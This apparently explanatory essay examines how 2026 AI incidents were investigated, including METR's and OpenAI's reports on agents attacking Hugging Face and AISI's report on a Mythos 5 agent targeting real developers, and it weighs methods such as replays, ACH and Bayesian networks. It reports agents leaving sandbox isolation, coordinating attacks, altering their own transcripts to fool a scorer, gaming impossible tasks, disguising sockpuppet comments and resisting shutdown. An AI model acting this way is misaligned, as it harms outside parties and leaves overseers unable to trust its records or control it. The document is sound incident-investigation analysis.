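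Some of the context needed for a replay may be missing. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the message history and a snapshot of the files as the minimum. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) says text records may not be enough when there is hidden state, irreversible actions or changes in outside services. If the company has lost the database's reply to the agent, it can write several plausible versions and run the replays with each. A result that holds for all of them doesn't depend on the lost text.

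The original tools may also be unsuitable for a rerun. The clerk may have corrected the supplier record, and the bank will object to 200 test payments. The investigator can give the agent the tools' recorded replies instead, but there will be no recorded reply when the agent does something new. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) has a similar limitation. It changes one of the model's replies in a conversation and then replays the user's later messages as recorded, although the user might have responded differently. The essay on model forensics suggests having a language model simulate the missing replies, which lets the run continue but may introduce errors. In the payment example, the investigator can avoid most of these problems by stopping each run at the payment command, before it reaches the bank.

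A model may notice that it is in a test and behave differently. In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's original setting, 33 per cent of Gemini's non-compliant runs mentioned the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. With the advance warning, there were fewer non-compliant runs, but 89 per cent of them mentioned it. A replay built from real records should look less artificial than an invented scenario, though a wrong date or a dummy bank could still reveal the test. Investigators can compare the runs that mention a test with those that don't, but this check misses suspicions that the model doesn't write down. In the Kimi K2.5 experiment, the two groups disclosed the client's activities at nearly the same rate.

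Edits can create text that the model would never have encountered or produced. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences inserted into a chain of thought to discourage blackmail had almost no effect. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. A clumsy edit can therefore make a real cause look irrelevant. For inputs such as emails, *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in research on misaligned models, recommends trying paraphrases and changes of format. Changing something that shouldn't matter also helps. *Propensity Inference* (2026) varies, among other things, the amount of unrelated material in the environment and the name of the tag around the model's reasoning. If renaming a tag changed the rate of wrong payments by 15 points, a 20-point effect from the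 email would be much weaker evidence that the email mattered.

These runs take time and money, so an investigator may want another model to predict what an edit would do. Karvonen and Marks (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated such experiments with CHIVE, a system that edits prompts and compares the responses. Anthropic reports that other models then tried to judge from the transcript whether a particular edit had changed the behaviour. Those that also had tools for reading the first model's internal activity did no better than a model with only the transcript. Training on the results of earlier experiments substantially improved the predictions, even in new settings. Such predictions could help an investigator decide which replays to run first.

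## How three investigations in 2026 organised their evidence

When the outside investigators of the Hugging Face hack arrived, OpenAI had already locked away the model that did most of the hacking. They couldn't run replays without it, so they had to work from records. Their report is one of three from August 2026 that show how investigators reason in practice.

The Hugging Face incident began in July, while OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. The company meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but many found a way to leave each other messages on an internal service, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, jointly examined the agents' behaviour. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day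 OpenAI published its own technical report.

Another incident happened in late July at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how agents taking a cyber security test acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it.

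| | METR and Redwood | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Three outsiders, on site for six days | Company staff, with advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike | The institute's own staff |
| Aim | Answer seven agreed questions | Reconstruct the activity, explain why safeguards failed, prevent a repeat | Find out what happened, why, and whether it had happened elsewhere |
| Main records | About 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files | System logs, evaluation runs and training runs | Transcripts of all 122 test runs |
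| Left out | How the behaviour arose in training, and how OpenAI responded | A review of staff decisions before the hack | An outside review, planned for later |

### The seven questions

METR had set out what an independent inquiry of this kind could look like in a proposal on 28 July, and it reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day. The agreement listed seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend them for release, internal use or only testing?
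2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What was the sequence of key actions?
4. What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did the agents take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did separate copies of the models collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the benchmark contribute to the behaviour?

The first six have close counterparts in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The list omits three topics from the proposal: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. As a result, it mostly covers what happened. Investigating the missing topics would have revealed more about why it happened and what to expect next, but would have required much more access, including to training records and to the model for experiments.

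METR's team spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for data, but it couldn't search the company's systems. It took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the model that METR couldn't query, a research prototype trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't use the prototype either. The company has kept the weights in restricted storage, so replays may still be possible. For now, METR's conclusions about why the prototype acted as it did depend on what the prototype wrote at the time.

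### Choosing the transcripts

On METR's first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, for a total of roughly 285. OpenAI had found them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This is a natural way to start, but the resulting set can't be used to estimate how common the behaviour was. Nearly every agent in it will look like an attacker, even if most agents overall refused to take part. The set will also tend to miss the events that led up to the attack, because agents that prepared the attack may not have mentioned Hugging Face.

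The company in the payment example would have the same problem if it collected only the transcripts that ended in a payment to the closed account. It would miss the runs in which the agent read a planted email and ignored it, which it needs to judge how often such emails work.

METR tested how much of the agents' activity its transcripts covered. It drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board, excluding files, and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face. METR found the agents behind three of these, and OpenAI found six with a more detailed search. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25 per cent of them. Although OpenAI had selected the transcripts for their relevance to the attack, they contained only a minority of the attack activity.

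On 3 August, METR asked for broader data but offered to proceed without it if the report could describe the gap. OpenAI chose to proceed because collecting the data would have taken substantial time. In its next draft, METR warned that it might be missing important events. OpenAI then checked the coverage itself, assembled a fuller dataset and invited the team back. The warning in the draft seems to have prompted OpenAI to collect the data after the initial request had not.

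The new set contained 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. OpenAI selected every ExploitGym run by either model between 7 and 13 July that contained the address of the message board. Because this rule selected agents that came across the board, whether or not they attacked anyone, METR could estimate that about 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The earlier set could not have provided that proportion.

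METR also used the fuller set to correct some of its earlier interpretations. The investigators had assumed that "PHASEONE", which recurred in the messages, was a project phase, but it turned out to be the name of an agent. That agent and its successor had started the board and organised much of the work on it. METR did not learn until this third visit that agents had succeeded in altering some of their own transcripts.

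METR then repeated its check with another 100 random messages. It found the exact action that wrote 93 of them, and for six more it found the agent but not the action, mostly because part of the transcript was missing. It concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board, and that it had records of a bit over 90 per cent. These estimates are sensible, but a sample of 100 leaves a margin of error. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 95 to almost 100 per cent for the share of messages traced to an agent, and about 86 to 97 per cent for the share traced to an exact action. METR separately estimated that 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity had disappeared when their environments restarted, which is consistent with the missing parts of the transcripts.

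Both the selection rule and the check start from the board, so neither would catch an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board. METR found agents communicating elsewhere, though it thinks they did so much less. The check also can't reveal deleted messages. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after other agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran it. METR saw agents try to delete or edit messages but saw none succeed, and considers it unlikely, though not impossible, that anyone materially altered the copy.

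### Altered entries and uncertain times

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contain entries that agents had altered, so that the recorded command or output didn't match what really ran. The agents wanted to fool an automatic scorer that they expected to read their transcripts. (They were wrong: OpenAI's scorer never looked at them.)

All the alterations that METR found were small tests and easy to spot. This offers limited reassurance, since a search is most likely to find the obvious cases. METR argues that there is a wide gap between these tests and tampering good enough to escape detection, so it would expect to have seen some cases in between. The argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how well the search would have caught those intermediate cases. METR acknowledges that the search missed several alterations it knew about, so the 7 per cent figure is a minimum.

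The altered entries make the transcripts less reliable as evidence, but they are not evidence against any particular finding. They probably do little to weaken METR's account of how the agents worked together, because the message board is a largely separate record of the same events. They matter more for a claim such as "this agent ran this command", which may depend on a single transcript line.

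The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. METR reconstructed them from moments when an agent saw a clock, estimated the times of the steps in between, and checked its estimates against 20 exact times from OpenAI. It found that the estimates were mostly accurate, but an error could reverse the order of two events that happened close together.

OpenAI's table of events puts the board's first message at 16:01 on 8 July, whereas METR puts the first message on the main board at about 23:00. OpenAI and METR are probably describing different events. According to METR, the agent that founded the board discovered that it could create entries there about seven hours before posting its first message, and made some test entries. OpenAI may have counted one of those tests as a message. The log can show that an agent created an entry at 16:01, but calling that entry a message is an inference.

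### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

METR's most direct attempt at a "why" question concerned 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. AI agents, which did most of METR's reading and made some errors, labelled the motives in each chain of thought. An agent could have several:

- 97 wanted information about the scorer, or access to it.
- 89 wanted solutions to their tasks, or records of other agents' attempts.
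- 66 wanted credentials or infrastructure that all the agents could use.
- 44 were exploring opportunistically.
- 25 were following an assignment from another agent.
- 25 hoped to reset the software they were supposed to exploit.
- 21 wanted to help other agents.

The AI analysts also picked a main motive for each agent. About 60 were mainly after the scorer, and about 30 were mainly after solutions or other agents' records. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

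OpenAI describes the same attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions. Neither report discusses this disagreement, because METR's team hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication and checking its claims was outside their remit. The disagreement matters for prevention because agents trying to get the answers might stop if they can't access them, while agents trying to fool a scorer might look for another target.

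None of the three inquiries drew an argument map. A map of METR's finding could look like this, with the same labels as the payment map:

```
F   The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer
├─ because E1  About 60 of 100 agents had this as their main motive
│  ├─ unless  U1  The AI analysts labelled the motives wrongly
│  └─ unless  U2  The chains of thought left out the real motives
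├─ because E2  The agents could already produce the expected
│              answers two days before the attack
└─ but     R1  89 of the 100 also wanted solutions or records
   └─ unless  U3  They wanted these to learn about the scorer
```

E2 seems to be the best evidence for METR's reading because it doesn't depend on the labels. The agents already had the answers, so they had little reason to steal them. But they also believed that the scorer would check how they had found each answer, so a record of a proper solution might still have been valuable. METR says that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to inspect the labels in detail, so U1 remains open. U2 is also open. A replay could test it, for example by telling the agents exactly how the scorer worked and seeing whether they still attacked, but this would require the same model, and OpenAI has restricted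 access to it.

### OpenAI's three causes

OpenAI's best-supported finding is that its agents were responsible. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its systems were broken into. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's internal server and the same outside account. These matches come from the records of two separate companies and would be very unlikely if someone else had been the attacker.

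The causes are less certain. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. Its main evidence on impossible tasks is a comparison. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The other 700 tasks made up 7 per cent. The two figures imply the following ratio:

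(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up on the board. This association is strong, but it doesn't separate the first cause from the second. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they could work, and an agent with an impossible task would probably keep working longer. Comparing solvable and unsolvable tasks at the same level of effort would help separate the two causes, but OpenAI reports participation at each level of effort without distinguishing between types of task.

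METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way. If that is right, models must have got correct answers to some of these impossible tasks by another route, so the unsolved tasks are not quite the same as the impossible ones.

OpenAI could also examine the model's training, which METR couldn't. It searched the chains of thought and outputs of past runs and found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during one training run used to produce the prototype. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about level, but the rate of more serious ones rose sharply. Training sometimes rewarded agents that had broken the rules, and OpenAI infers that this reinforced the rule-breaking.

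OpenAI acknowledges that the searchers had the benefit of hindsight, since they knew by then what to look for. Hindsight is less of a problem for the trend than for a raw count, provided that they searched early and late training in the same way. But a rise during training doesn't alone show that training caused the events of July. OpenAI says only that training "likely" made the idea of using the service as a message board more evident to the agents.

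The word "rare" is harder to accept, because OpenAI's own chronology begins in the spring, with agents in unrelated training tasks. One was filling in a spreadsheet that depended on files it couldn't open, and another left a note asking other agents for a missing file. These episodes support the idea that impossible tasks push agents out of bounds, but they also show that the conditions for the incident had been developing for two months. Agents improvising message boards was apparently not rare, though a multi-day attack on another company may have been.

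OpenAI expresses less doubt than METR. It dates many events to the minute, uses careful labels such as "earliest confirmed", and often reports that it found "no evidence" of something. Readers can judge such a finding only if they know how thorough the search was. OpenAI also makes the counterfactual claim that its production safeguards would have detected the incident.

### AISI's 10 runs

AISI had far fewer records, so it didn't have to choose among them. Its monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. They then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and manual analysis, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them.

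| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs weren't independent, so the figures of 21 per cent for Mythos 5 and 3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol aren't reliable estimates of how often each model misbehaves. AISI explains that most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity, and that one agent left accounts and instructions for others, which later agents found and used. Some of the nine Mythos runs may have gone wrong only because an earlier one did.

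Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI's 35-page technical report names five possible factors, including disabled safeguards, internet access and the lack of explicit prohibitions. AISI's shorter account adds the agent's persistence and the difficulty of the task. Together they give this list:

- The agent kept pursuing its goal when the intended routes failed.
- The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules.
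- AISI had given the agents open internet access, without monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran.
- Nobody had told the agents what they mustn't do on the internet.
- AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse.

AISI offers counter-evidence to only one of these. In some runs the agent behaved the same way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. The faulty prompt therefore wasn't a but-for cause in those runs, though it may have made the behaviour more likely in others. To check whether it did, a reader would need to know how many runs had the faulty prompt and how many of those went wrong, but AISI reports neither number.

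Every run was designed with internet access and with the safeguards switched off, so these conditions can't explain why 10 runs went wrong and 112 didn't. They may still have been necessary for the failures, since an agent without internet access couldn't have contacted anybody. Investigators should give these conditions a lot of weight when trying to prevent a repeat, but should look at what differed between the runs when trying to understand Mythos 5.

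AISI acknowledges that it couldn't settle whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute called the behaviour "potentially deceptive", and the qualifier seems justified. The programmer Willison (2026) describes a diagram from the technical report, in which a summary of the agent's reasoning shows that it planned to make a supporting comment from a second account look like independent feedback. This is strong evidence that the agent meant to mislead whoever read the comment, but weak evidence that it thought the reader was real, since it would have had to mislead a simulated maintainer too. The agent had also apparently chosen its target because it mistakenly believed the project was connected to the test, which slightly favours the view that it thought it was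 still in the test.

### Rankings and probabilities

None of the three accounts ranks rival causes or gives a probability for any of them. OpenAI names three causes that acted together, and AISI lists its factors without indicating which mattered most. METR's answer to the seventh question is that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat, which led them to the package service, where they found the board and one another. This explanation is plausible, and METR has evidence for most of its steps, but METR doesn't compare it with an alternative. The count of motives among the 100 agents is the closest thing to a ranking in any of the reports.

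The percentages METR gives mostly concern the quality of its records. This was probably a good use of six days, because somebody else can check an estimate that the transcripts cover 90 per cent of the activity by repeating the sampling, as OpenAI did with the earlier set, but nobody could have done the same for an estimate that persistence was 40 per cent responsible.

METR's practice most resembles eliminative argumentation, though METR doesn't use the term. For each important claim about its data, such as "the set is nearly complete" or "nobody edited the board", it records the reasons for doubt, what it did about them and which doubts remain. But many of these doubts are in METR's footnotes, which number more than 120, and readers have to work out which findings each doubt affects. A few small maps showing these links would have made this much easier.

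### What critics said, and what nobody investigated

Critics of AISI have focused on its test rather than its reasoning. Willison was surprised that the institute had run these agents without restricting their network access. Since the institute had also turned off the safeguards, Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets. AISI partly concedes the point in its report. It says such settings have been common practice and that it once judged the risk acceptable, but didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Still, the 44 runs by other models produced no unsanctioned actions, so the set-up can't be the whole explanation.

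Out-Law mentions that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off how powerful the new models are. This is hard to reconcile with the Hugging Face case, because Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents.

METR's independence is open to more serious questions. OpenAI set the dates that the inquiry covered, selected the transcripts and could remove non-public information from the report. It limited the public version to 30 verbatim extracts from chains of thought, while the private version had more than 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR stands by its findings, but admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions.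 It deserves credit for admitting this, but readers can't tell which decisions were affected.

The largest gap concerns people. OpenAI's chronology shows that the company had several warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised that it didn't need to stop.
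- On 5 July, responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of the package service.
- On 7 July, the tests resumed. The break-in at Hugging Face began four days later.

OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents didn't know about the message board or see its significance at the time, which is the kind of missing feedback that Leveson's CAST method is designed to find. But OpenAI left its review of these processes for later, and METR's agreement excluded them. Readers can therefore learn much about why agents joined an attack on 11 July, but almost nothing about why a person thought on 27 June that it was reasonable to let the test continue. That decision will become harder to explain as staff memories fade, while the agents' reasons will remain in the transcripts.

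AISI has begun auditing past tests for behaviour that nobody noticed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the historical transcripts contain close to four million messages. AISI also intends to have METR review the incident, and was still working out the scope of that review when it published.

In September, METR announced a further inquiry at Anthropic, which on 30 July had disclosed three incidents in its own cyber tests. The OpenAI inquiry suggests that such work should begin only after there is a neutral rule for selecting transcripts and permission to interview the people who decided whether to stop the tests.

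## Whether structured methods make conclusions more accurate

None of the three inquiries of August 2026 published a matrix of hypotheses or a Bayesian network. This affected the accuracy of their findings only if such methods help people reach the right answer. Most of the relevant experiments come from intelligence analysis, where people also judge rival explanations from patchy evidence.

An experiment can measure accuracy only if somebody knows the right answer. Where nobody does, researchers often measure coherence, meaning whether a person's judgements fit together. For example, the probabilities of rival explanations should add up to 100 per cent. Others assess the quality of the written reasoning, but someone can do well on both measures and still reach the wrong conclusion.

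### A trial of ACH with 50 analysts

The most useful trial of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which ranks hypotheses by the evidence against them, involved 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation. They had an average of 14 months' experience. Half of them, chosen at random, had half a day of ACH training before the test and had to use the method. The others had the training afterwards and could work as they liked. Two papers report the results and are easily mistaken for reports of separate trials. Mandel and colleagues examined the probabilities the analysts gave, and Dhami and colleagues examined their written working.

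The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's size, how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, and which of the 12 the man had. He had taken a truth serum, so they could trust his answers. If the characteristics are independent, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 46 per cent for the Conda tribe, 31 for Dengo, 15 for Bango and 8 for Acanda. Dengo is the largest tribe, so an analyst who looked only at size would have got the answer wrong.

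| Result | Trained in ACH | Not yet trained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in the four probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Took the sizes of the tribes into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Checked whether different assumptions would change the conclusion | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

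Neither group did well. Picking a tribe at random would be right a quarter of the time, and assigning probabilities at random would give an average error of 33 points.

The trial was too small to show much about how ACH affects the number of right answers. The 95 per cent interval for the effect runs from about 24 percentage points worse to 29 points better. The error in the probabilities is a finer measure, and its interval runs from about 11 points worse to 2 points better. This is weak evidence that ACH makes judgements worse, but fairly good evidence that half a day's training brings no large improvement on a task like this one.

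The training did make analysts much better at judging which characteristics were useful for telling the tribes apart. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a statistical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the untrained analysts. But the trained analysts' probability estimates were no better, perhaps because ACH gives little guidance on combining the evidence.

Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed ACH's central rule, which is to count only the evidence against each hypothesis, while 19 also counted the evidence in favour. Of the 25 untrained analysts, 14 drew an ACH-style table without being told to. The trial therefore compares trained and untrained analysts, and can't show whether using a table improves accuracy.

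Mandel and colleagues also tried a much simpler remedy. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100 per cent cut the average error from 23 points to 15, and averaging the adjusted probabilities across all 50 analysts cut it to 9. Much of this improvement is arithmetic, since the same adjustment cut the error of random numbers from 33 points to 21. But averaging also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which it couldn't do for random numbers. Averaging across groups of three gave most of the reduction in error. In the payment example, the company could ask three people to separately assign probabilities to H1, H2 and H3 and then average them, which would take an afternoon.

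### Trials with less tidy evidence

Because real investigators don't receive their evidence as exact percentages, Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates six invented criminal cases with vague words such as "likely" and informants of varying reliability. These more realistic cases had no correct answers, so the study could measure whether judgments were coherent but not whether they were accurate. The people using ACH did no better than the control group on any of several tests. They also tended to treat uninformative evidence as if it favoured one side.

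Karvetski and Mandel describe another experiment directly relevant to the payment matrix. Users of ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as independent evidence, and making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency. An investigator makes the same mistake by counting the agent's chain of thought and its later explanation as two separate points against H1.

Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, looked for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They gave 191 law students a criminal case with a main suspect and let them choose six of 24 questions, whose answers could either incriminate the suspect further or point towards innocence. Both the students who had learned analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and the control group, who had only read about biases, chose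 more questions that might clear the suspect than questions that might confirm guilt. The control group therefore showed no confirmation bias for ACH to reduce. Only about a third of the students who had learned ACH said they had used its matrix.

Mandel worked on several of these studies and has long criticised ACH, so a trial by a neutral team would be valuable. But the earlier studies that Dhami and colleagues review offer little support for ACH, because they were very small and mostly measured confirmation bias. In one study of 24 participants, ACH reduced the bias in people without experience of analysis but not in those with it.

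### Argument maps and the quality of reasoning

Studies of argument maps rarely measure whether people reach the right conclusion about an uncertain event. In *Argument Mapper*, Wright, Sheffield and Santosa (2017) tested their own mapping software on 16 experienced analysts from eight organisations. All 16 found it easy to use and understand, and 94 per cent thought it would be useful to them. The analysts had to argue for an explanation of the pilot Amelia Earhart's disappearance. There is no agreed explanation, so nobody could score their accuracy.

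Dhami and colleagues describe an experiment by Murukannaiah and others that measured reasoning more directly. Twenty students used either plain ACH or a version that also asked for the premises of each argument and the questions that might undermine it. Those using the expanded version searched more completely, stated more of their assumptions and produced reasoning that was easier to repeat. These advantages help when a colleague has to check the work, but the study doesn't establish that the students' conclusions were better.

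Teachers have also tried argument mapping in university courses, usually testing students' critical thinking before and after. These tests have right answers, but students only analyse finished arguments. An investigator mapping the payment example must also discover that the supplier record contains the same account number as the email.

### Bayesian networks built by teams

The largest improvements come from BARD, software that groups use to build a Bayesian network. Following the Delphi technique, members exchange views anonymously, without meeting, and a facilitator guides them towards a reasoned consensus. Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, randomly assigned 256 people either to one of 25 teams using BARD or to work alone with Google's office software. Over five weeks, they tackled three problems that tested both the accuracy of their numbers and whether they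 fell for tempting fallacies. The teams did better on every problem, by between 1.4 and 2.2 standard deviations of the individuals' scores. If those scores follow a bell curve, the average team beat about 92 per cent of the individuals on the problem with the smallest difference.

This comparison changes the number of people as well as the tool. A team of eight with pen and paper might also beat most individuals. Korb and colleagues acknowledge that they tested BARD as a whole, so they can't say how much each part contributed. An earlier experiment from the same project, *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (2020), gives a better idea of what the networks add. Individuals who learned to build them with BARD scored 0.8 standard deviations higher on complex probability problems than individuals who had only general training in probabilistic reasoning. That is still a large difference.

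The problems were also of a kind that Bayesian networks handle well. One involved dependent evidence, such as a second medical test that shares the errors of the first. Another involved "explaining away". If either rain or a sprinkler could have made a lawn wet, the wet grass makes both more probable, but learning that it rained should return the probability that the sprinkler was on to its original value. People find these adjustments difficult, while a Bayesian network makes them automatically. Korb and colleagues compare the network to a calculator, which gives the right total only if the user enters the right figures.

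In the payment example, BARD would keep an investigator from treating the agent's two statements as independent evidence only if someone had drawn the arrow between them. The investigator would still have to estimate the likelihoods.

No independent test has confirmed these results. IARPA, the US intelligence research agency that funded the project, planned its own test of BARD and three competing systems. So many of the largely unpaid volunteers dropped out that IARPA ended the test without usable data. The developers had expected this and ran their own trial with paid participants, on problems from their own team.

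### AI tools that find the failed step

An AI analyst can read a transcript much faster than a person, and researchers have begun to test whether it finds the right cause. They call the task failure attribution. The Who&When benchmark of 2025 concerns failures by groups of AI agents, and asks both which agent was responsible and which step was decisive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on AgentOps*, set out its definition of such a step. Let σ be the failed run, and let g(σ, i) be the same run with step i corrected. The function f is 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails. Step i is then decisive if:

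f(σ) = 0 and f(g(σ, i)) = 1

Finding the step is harder than finding the agent. Suppose the company in the payment example uses one agent to read emails, one to look up suppliers and one to make payments, and the run has 60 steps. A tool that guessed at random would name the right agent a third of the time, but the right step less than 2 per cent of the time. Knowing the step is also more useful. If the tool names only the supplier agent, an engineer still has to find out whether that agent opened the wrong record or misread the right one, and these faults need different repairs.

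More than one step can fit the definition. Correcting the supplier lookup would have saved the £40,000, but so would correcting the payment command just before the agent sent it. A benchmark that accepts one answer per run needs a rule for choosing between them, such as taking the earliest. Under that rule, a tool that identifies the later step is marked wrong, even though correcting that step would also have prevented the loss. A high score therefore partly reflects agreement with the benchmark's rule.

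Wang and colleagues consider the definition too limited for another reason. It covers only steps within the run, and they would include problems in the prompt before the run starts, as well as runs that finish normally but give a wrong answer. By their broader standard, a tool should also be able to report that the agents had no instructions on which supplier record to prefer. Even this standard might leave out the manager's decision to switch off the approval check, because the transcript doesn't record it.

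Carrying out the proposed repair, as Canale and Soulis did in 2026, is one way to avoid relying on a disputed answer key. The best model in their test beat the placebo by more than 50 percentage points, which is strong evidence that current models can find a place where a different action would have helped. But that place may not be where the failure began. The test also relied on being able to restart the tasks and on defining success in advance.

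### Fault trees drafted from reports

Mylius has used language models at an earlier stage, to suggest causes for fault trees based on reports of AI incidents. A draft tree can be useful even if many of its branches are wrong, because an investigator can cross out causes that the evidence excludes. A missing branch is a more serious error. If a news report on the payment example mentioned the planted email but not the approval check, a model using that report might omit the check from its tree, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

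Such trees are difficult to score because nobody has established the full set of causes for most incidents. Sidhu and colleagues argue that organisations collect inconsistent information about incidents, which makes any later analysis shallower and less accurate. They also note that nobody has applied any of the AI Incident Database's classification schemes to the whole database. A fairer test would use incidents that somebody later investigated thoroughly. Researchers would give the model only the first news reports, then count how many of the investigators' factors it suggested and how many others it invented.

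### METR's AI analysts

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows how AI analysts can make mistakes when investigating a real incident. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol agents, often in large nested teams, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent left out a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

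The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with an innocent-sounding description. The analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst reviewed the case and suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

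That second opinion added little, because the two analysts probably tended to miss the same things. Two analysts who each miss 20 per cent of deceptive acts will together miss only 4 per cent if their misses are independent, but still 20 per cent if they miss the same ones. This is a good reason to cross-check with models from a different family, as the October 2026 guidance from NIST and other US agencies recommends.

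Some results depended heavily on the instructions given to the analysts. Under a narrow reading of the question, an estimated 20 per cent or more of agents had a clear interest in altering their transcripts, compared with around 50 per cent in earlier estimates that used looser criteria. A person given vague criteria would have the same difficulty, but would be more likely to ask what the question meant.

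METR also couldn't rule out that its analysts had lied. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and METR worried that reading about agents working together might encourage it to protect them. The investigators didn't notice any lies, but they weren't confident they would have noticed them.

They defend using AI analysts by saying the inquiry would have been completely infeasible in the time available without them. A rough calculation supports this. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that models process. If the average were only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each transcript and 65,000 hours for all 1,300, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

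This shows that METR needed the AI analysts, but not that their work was accurate. The investigators think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They tried to check the analysts' work by hand, but found many passages hard to interpret without a lot of context.

A small random check would still have been worthwhile, because it gives readers an error rate. If a person checked 100 of the analysts' labels at random and found 10 mistakes, the true error rate would probably be between 5 and 18 per cent. The labels would then be accurate enough to support a claim that most of the attacking agents wanted to learn about the scorer, but not a claim that depended on a difference of a few percentage points.

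### From known answers to real incidents

Dhami and colleagues expect ACH to do even worse on real problems than in their trial, because real evidence can be vague, unreliable or deliberately misleading. They may be right about its use for weighing evidence. But the instructions gave the analysts all four hypotheses, and 48 of the 50 analysts listed them, so the trial couldn't show whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise have missed. That may be its main benefit after an AI incident.

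A little evidence on this point comes from real work. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* reviewed a limited sample of intelligence publications and found that the minority that used structured techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes. The techniques may not be the cause, because analysts who choose to use them may be more thorough anyway.

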